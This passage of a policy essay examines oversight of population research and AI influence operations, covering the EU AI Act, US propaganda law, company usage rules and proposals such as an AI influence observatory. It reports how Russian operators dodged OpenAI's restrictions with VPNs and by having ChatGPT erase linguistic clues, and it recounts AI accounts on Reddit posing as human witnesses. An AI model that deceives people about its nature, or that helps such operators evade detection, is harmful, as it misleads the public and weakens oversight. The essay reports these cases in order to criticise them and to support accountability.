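These episodes suggest what can be called the displacement argument against exposing projects. Exposure makes open work harder for a project's sponsor, but the sponsor still wants the results. The work therefore continues in secret, or in companies that outsiders cannot inspect, and is less accountable than before.

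Project Camelot is the strongest evidence that exposure can lead to more secrecy. The project was unclassified, but the Army classified much of the research that followed, and gave foreign objections as its reason. The Pentagon's news sites are a milder example. The newest ones, launched after researchers had exposed the earlier fake accounts, are vaguer about their sponsor than the older ones.

But the open work often wasn't accountable, though the argument assumes it was. Facebook's users, for example, learned of the emotion experiment only after it was over. Some sponsors also preferred secrecy before anyone exposed them. One of Camelot's participants had discussed hiding the source of the money months before Nutini lied about it, and Meta had dropped Project Mercury a year before Haugen's leak.

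Exposure has also stopped research, or its publication, outright. The Tuskegee study ended in 1972, within months of a press report about it, and no secret successor is on record. India stopped the Himalayan border study, and the Zurich researchers gave up publishing their Reddit results. In each case, either someone other than the sponsor could act, or the work was worth little to the sponsor once it was public. The Army, by contrast, was still willing to spend millions on Camelot's questions, and it kept control of the research.

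The displacement argument therefore applies when a sponsor keeps both its motive and its control. It is a reason to demand more than a project's cancellation, but it does not show that silence would have been better. If Galtung had kept quiet, the Army would have carried out the five country studies it planned.

### Independence, refusal and publication

The table compares four overseers. Congress belongs in it because it controlled the money.

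| Overseer | Answered to | Main test | What escaped | Effect on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Affairs Research Council | The State Department | Would the project embarrass the government? | University grants, natural science | 6 refusals in 284 reviews |
| University review boards | The researchers' own institution, under federal rules | Are the risks and the consent acceptable? | Most company research, authorised intelligence work | Few refusals, but fewer than 20% of proposals approved unchanged |
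| Facebook's review group | Facebook's management | Do the benefits outweigh the downsides? | Whatever managers approved themselves | No figures published |
| Congress, under the Mansfield Amendment | Voters | Does the research serve a military purpose? | Research with a clear military use | Pentagon funding of universities fell by nearly two-thirds, under this and other political pressure |

The power to refuse mattered but was not enough. The Zurich ethics committee could only advise, and the researchers ignored much of its advice. Facebook's group had a veto, but outsiders do not know whether the group used it. Publication did not stop any project by itself, but it allowed outsiders to judge the overseer. Without it, Meta's critics had to rely on leaks and court filings.

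Of the four overseers, Congress had the largest effect. It was independent of the Pentagon, and it changed what universities did for decades. But an independent body can still apply the wrong test, and Congress's test had nothing to do with the people whom researchers study. The review boards have the most suitable test but are less independent. Four overseers are too few to show which feature caused these effects, especially as the Vietnam War was pushing Congress in the same direction.

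Of the overseers, the parliaments of Chile and India answered most directly to the people under study. Chile's deputies investigated Camelot in public, and India's government refused entry to research funded by the American government. Both bodies also had interests of their own, as Galtung warned. Their power depended on researchers needing to enter the country, and a foreign sponsor that uses AI to simulate a population, or to write to it from abroad, does not need to enter.

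## Rules for AI systems that model or influence populations

Sponsors can write to a country's people from abroad without needing permission to enter, but the European Union still claims authority over some of them. Its AI Act applies to providers, who develop AI systems and supply them under their own name, and to deployers, who use them. Providers and deployers based outside the Union must also comply if they intend people inside it to see the output.

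### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

The Act takes effect in stages. The table combines dates from the European Commission's *AI Act* page, Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) and FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, including harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to disclose AI |
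| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output from older generative systems, and a ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for "high-risk" systems, postponed from August 2026 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list four conditions that must all hold for the ban on manipulation to apply. Someone must supply or use an AI system. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, since a model can pick it up in training. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent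 of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Reddit accounts that posed as witnesses used a deceptive technique, but nobody measured the distress they caused, so a regulator would have struggled to show significant harm. The EU's AI Act also exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for science, and the European Commission cites research on people's responses to deceptive AI as an example of lawful use. Facebook's emotion experiment probably wouldn't have breached the Act either, because its measured effects were tiny and a program that checks posts against a list of words may not count as AI.

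The Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly because the fines are so high. A narrow interpretation is reasonable for a chatbot that encourages suicide, where the harm is easy to recognise. It works badly for elections, because a small covert shift in opinion could decide a referendum without harming any individual voter in a way that a regulator would call significant.

The Act separately classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight, but only from December 2027. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for organising a campaign. A party that tests slogans on simulated voters could argue that its tool falls within this exception, although real voters will see the slogan it chooses.

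### What Europeans must now be told

The disclosure duties in the EU's AI Act come closer to addressing the old complaints about secrecy. Providers must design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to bots on social media. Under the guidelines, an AI agent that deals with people while carrying out a task must also disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. This is the nearest thing in European AI law to a general duty to name the sponsor, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

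The Commission also says that a notice is not clear if people can easily overlook it, for example because it is in the terms of use or under layers of menus.

A different rule covers published text on matters of public interest. Anyone who uses AI to write such text must label it, unless a person has reviewed the substance and somebody holds editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, not just the spelling. The publisher may identify the responsible editor in the website's terms and conditions, a place the Commission considers too obscure for the AI label itself. If La Tilde came under the Act, its makers could avoid labelling its articles by checking the facts and naming a responsible body where few readers would look.

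The Act probably doesn't cover La Tilde. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army also isn't bound by the Act when it uses an ordinary commercial chatbot for those purposes, though the chatbot's maker still has to comply. A Spanish reader therefore has a stronger legal claim to know that an airline's chatbot is a machine than to know that a foreign army's is.

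Simulated populations raise no disclosure duty because nobody talks to them. The duties also do not restrict content. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* summarises the rules for companies as requiring openness about AI without restricting what people use it for.

### American protection for Americans

American law restricts military influence operations aimed at Americans more tightly than those aimed at foreigners. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Military information support operations in information environment* has barred the Defense Department from spending money on clandestine information operations designed to influence American politics, policies or media, or the opinions of "United States persons". An older provision of the Code, *Prohibition on use of funds for publicity or propaganda purposes*, forbids Pentagon spending on propaganda inside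 the country unless Congress has authorised it. MountainRunner's *No, the Smith-Mundt Act does not apply to the Defense Department* (2023) explains that the Smith-Mundt Act of 1948, which many people credit with these protections, has only ever covered the State Department and government broadcasters. It adds that a Pentagon lawyer's 2006 memo helped to spread the mistake.

Neither provision protects foreign audiences. Congress instead requires the Defense Secretary to tell its defence committees about each new plan within 48 hours of its start, including the intended audience, the methods and the cost. The CIA generally needs a finding by the president, and must notify Congress beforehand, to influence another country's politics while hiding American sponsorship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*. The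 military is exempt from this procedure because the U.S. Code classes its clandestine information operations as a "traditional military activity". A regional commander can therefore approve a secret campaign that would need the president's approval if the CIA ran it.

The ban at home makes sense because voters are supposed to control the government, and a government that secretly shapes their opinions weakens that control. This argument does not apply to Colombians, who do not elect the American president. But Galtung's argument about Camelot does, because Colombians are entitled to settle their own politics without a foreign army's secret involvement. The domestic argument explains why Congress might protect Americans more strictly, but not why foreigners' only protection should be a report to a committee they cannot petition.

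The line is also hard to maintain online. The ban depends on what an operation is designed to do, so it does not apply when an American happens to read La Tilde's English pages. Software that argues with strangers cannot reliably distinguish a reader in Bogotá from a Colombian American in Miami.

Some American states restrict deceptive bots. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from using a bot that hides its artificial identity to deceive someone into buying something or to influence a vote in an election. This law would not have covered the Reddit accounts either, because they were trying to win arguments.

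### Company rules and what they catch

AI companies' own rules apply to customers in most of the world. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy forbids political campaigning, lobbying, and foreign or domestic election interference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relaxed its rules on political content a month earlier but still forbade uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters for a campaign.

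OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company enforced its rules by banning a group of ChatGPT accounts that were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the operators used VPNs to disguise their location. They also told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic clues that they were Russian. The institute claimed that prominent figures such as Noam Chomsky were among its experts, and it published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copied from elsewhere. The posts reached few people, though some of the operation's Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

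The operators lost their ChatGPT accounts in the ban, but they kept their Telegram channels and the website, most of which OpenAI's models had not written. They could also switch to a model that no company supervises. In *Weaponising AI*, Olejnik (2026) expects professionals to prefer openly published models that run on their own computers, because an AI company can easily detect and cut off customers who use its servers. He knew of no government agency or platform that was systematically identifying large influence operations run with AI. Published takedowns therefore don't show how many operations go unnoticed.

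An American company has exposed its own government in this way at least once. In November 2022, Meta publicly linked the fake accounts that DiResta and her colleagues had found to people associated with the US military. But Meta was policing accounts on its own platform. An AI company that sells its models to the Pentagon would be exposing a customer, so there is reason to doubt that it would do the same.

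In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a risk to test for before releasing a model. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy on dangerous capabilities it first published in December 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and models acting on their own. The first version barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still scored "high" in any category after safeguards. The revised framework covered only risks of severe harm, meaning roughly thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit this definition and that it would instead rely on its usage rules, instructions to its models not to manipulate political views, and investigations of misuse.

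OpenAI's position was defensible. Experiments with volunteers show shifts of several points on an attitude scale, which is far less serious than a pandemic, and the eight-week experiment with a covert assistant found almost no effect. But a usage rule applies only after release and only on the company's own service, whereas a test before release can stop a model from being released. The definition of severe harm also excludes the damage critics worry about most, such as a stolen election, which might kill nobody.

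### Norms from the old complaints

Most complaints about the earlier projects suggest a rule for AI. The simplest rule is to name the sponsor wherever people see the message, because they judge a message partly by its source. Under this rule, the Pentagon's news sites would have had to put the responsible command's name on every advertisement. The rule would not have helped the Afghans whom Human Terrain Teams questioned, because they could already see that soldiers were involved.

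People should also know when an AI is speaking, so that they can discount any personal experience it claims. A disclosure rule would have ended the Reddit experiment as it was run, because the forum's moderators would have removed the accounts. It would not have affected Facebook's emotion experiment, because users there saw only posts written by their friends.

Some projects affect people who cannot individually refuse, either because the intervention reaches everyone or because a model built from some people's data also describes the rest. The best available substitute for individual consent is a public decision, made before the work starts, by a body that the group recognises. If SORO had asked Chile's Chamber of Deputies about Camelot, it would almost certainly have said no, and the Army would have learned this without the scandal. Community consent also requires a body independent enough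 to refuse, so asking would have been worthless in Baghdad, where the coalition had created the local councils and they depended on it.

Information collected to understand a population, and simulations built from it, should not be used to select individuals to attack or detain, because people who agree to describe their village have not agreed to help an army choose whom to arrest. This rule would have required the Human Terrain System to keep its reports separate from the brigade's intelligence files, and an access log open to outsiders would have shown whether it did. The rule would not have affected the 1966 version of Politica, which contained no real people. European law already forbids AI that predicts whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them (Article 5, artificialintelligenceact.eu). But the law excludes military uses, so an army can still do this to villagers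 abroad.

An organisation that wants a result is badly placed to judge whether other people should bear the risk of getting it, so someone independent should be able to refuse approval. The Zurich ethics committee had doubts about the Reddit study but could only give advice. If it had held a veto, and changes to the design had needed its approval, it could have held up the study until the researchers met its conditions. Independent review might not have stopped Camelot, though. A reviewer asking the usual questions about risk and consent would have seen interviews with willing adults, and might well have approved them. Galtung objected to the kind of long-range effects that American boards are told to ignore, so a reviewer of systems that model populations would need permission to ask what the findings are for.

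Finally, sponsors should publish results and failures. This would let outsiders judge the overseers and help researchers avoid repeating a failed test on new people. Under such a rule, Meta would have had to release Project Mercury with whatever caveats it thought necessary, and others could have run a better study. Publication doesn't ensure timely notice, since people learned of Facebook's emotion experiment only when it was published, two years too late. If publication is voluntary, it also puts honest companies at a disadvantage, because those that keep quiet avoid the outcry. The duty to publish must therefore bind every company that runs such tests, or the careful ones will stop publishing.

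Publishing results could help propagandists by showing which methods work. Researchers can reduce but not eliminate this risk by reporting the size of an effect and the general method without releasing the exact instructions they gave the model. A determined operator can still run the same comparisons privately.

### Do labels weaken persuasion?

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether labels change how persuasive AI-written messages are. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6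 per cent believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much they changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they would share it.

The experiment used ordinary arguments about policies that few people feel strongly about. A label should matter most when a message depends on the writer's life story, and none of these messages did, so the result is weak evidence about what a label would do when an AI poses as a rape survivor. The result fits the experiment on unfounded beliefs, in which recognising the AI also made no difference.

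This should disappoint anyone who supports labels as a defence against propaganda. But the case for telling people who is addressing them does not depend on making them harder to persuade. A patient has a right to know that a drug trial is a trial, even if knowing would not change her decision to join. Labels also let people act on the information in other ways, such as leaving a conversation or banning machines from their forum.

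If a political chatbot persuades people by making more claims than anyone can check, limiting how much it may write in one reply would probably protect them better than telling them it is a chatbot. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed. Nobody seems to have tried such a limit outside an experiment.

### Rivals, researchers and whole publics

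The most common objection to such rules is that hostile governments will ignore them, and they will, as the operators of the International Burke Institute ignored OpenAI's. Rules for Western companies and armies would therefore not stop foreign propaganda, and might make it slightly more effective. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook and colleagues, 2020) found that attaching warnings to some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem more accurate. If honest organisations label their AI-generated text, readers may similarly assume that a person wrote any text without a label.

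This is a real drawback and a reason to teach people that a missing label proves nothing, but it does not justify deceiving civilians because a rival does. The norms limit what a government or company may do to people who have not wronged it, and a rival's bad conduct does not change what those people are owed. The norms could still allow a narrow exception for deceiving enemy forces in wartime, which soldiers already expect.

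Defenders also need realistic experiments, and European law leaves room for them. Under the Commission's guidelines on disclosure, researchers testing whether people can recognise an AI voice would not have to say which voice is artificial. As the Reddit case shows, this freedom leaves the ethics board as the main safeguard, so the board's power to refuse a study matters more. The exemption applies only while the system serves no purpose except research, so a company cannot avoid the disclosure duty by calling a product launch an experiment.

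Asking a whole public for its consent would be impractical for most projects, and unnecessary for something like a simulated panel of cereal buyers. The requirement makes sense for a small number of projects, such as a foreign government's study of revolt or a platform's experiment on an election. Parliaments already decide comparable questions, and a panel of randomly chosen residents could do so where no parliament is suitable. The harder problem is that a majority may agree to a project that harms a minority, for example a simulated survey that misrepresents them. Where individuals can be asked, their consent should therefore be required as well.

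AI works on a much larger scale than the old programs did, which weakens some comparisons with them. An officer could read every leaflet before printing it, but no one can read a million conversations, which is why the Special Operations Command wanted agents. A reviewer would have to examine the instructions given to the software and a random sample of what it wrote. Galtung's objection that a foreign army has no business managing a country's politics applies equally to forty reports and forty million messages.

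### An observatory for AI influence

In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues propose new institutions to deal with swarms, large groups of AI accounts that coordinate with each other, adapt to replies and pass for many independent people. They argue that citizens may mistake a swarm's messages for public opinion. They also report evidence that earlier campaigns achieved little. One per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of the Russian content posted around the 2016 American election, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. They fear that AI removes the shortage of human labour that limited those campaigns.

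Their main institutional proposal is an AI Influence Observatory backed by the United Nations. Platforms and AI companies would send it anonymised signs of coordinated activity, and independent laboratories would add reports from the public. The observatory would issue rapid warnings, ranking incidents by its confidence about the source and the civic harm it expected. It would also keep an open database of confirmed operations. Its board would include rotating delegates from member states, independent engineers and civil society groups.

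The database is the strongest part of the plan, because the public now depends on companies choosing to report what they find. The board is the weakest part, because several of the governments entitled to send delegates run influence operations themselves, and a delegate from Moscow or Washington would have a strong reason to dispute an embarrassing finding. Ranking incidents by expected harm would also require forecasting how people will react, which simulations have so far done badly. And a system that looks for coordinated fake accounts might miss the Pentagon's newer sites, which now find readers through paid advertising.

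Schroeder and colleagues make several smaller proposals. Platforms would run simulated swarms against their own defences before each election. Users could install an "AI shield", software on their own device that marks suspicious posts. AI companies would run standard tests of every leading model's persuasiveness and publish the scores before release. This would restore something like the check that OpenAI dropped. The tests would still need volunteers, but companies would have to recruit them before release instead of learning from the public afterwards.

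They also want defensive AI agents to answer propaganda with accurate messages, under human supervision and with a clear watermark. The watermark would show that a machine wrote the messages, but not on whose behalf. A government that deployed such agents would be running an influence operation, and it should have to identify itself as the source.

### Engineers in place of anthropologists

Camelot and the Human Terrain System both needed scholars, whose professional associations could argue about the work in public. AI companies employ engineers from many backgrounds, who need no licence and share no association with the standing that the American Anthropological Association had among anthropologists. The lack of such an association is a limited loss, because the anthropologists' protest did not stop the Human Terrain System, and the Army hired other people instead. AI companies would find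 it harder to replace their best researchers, so those researchers have more power than the anthropologists had.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It withdrew the promise in February 2025. That April the Financial Times reported that about 300 employees of Google DeepMind in London were trying to join a trade union, partly because of the reversal. A union would at least give staff a lasting organisation to defend any future promise.

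The closest parallel to the anthropologists' revolt came in February 2026, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop two limits on the military's use of its models, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to refuse the same demands. Unlike the anthropologists, they acted before the work had begun and addressed their own employers. But OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within days.

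The episode suggests that staff can draw attention to a contract more easily than they can stop it. They also depend on their employers for pay and company shares, much as many leading social scientists in 1965 depended on government contracts. Many will not know enough to object, like the engineer who tunes a model's Spanish for an unnamed client.

The letter's signatories objected to domestic surveillance, as Congress had to domestic propaganda. After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI amended its agreement to rule out the intentional surveillance of Americans, but not of foreigners.
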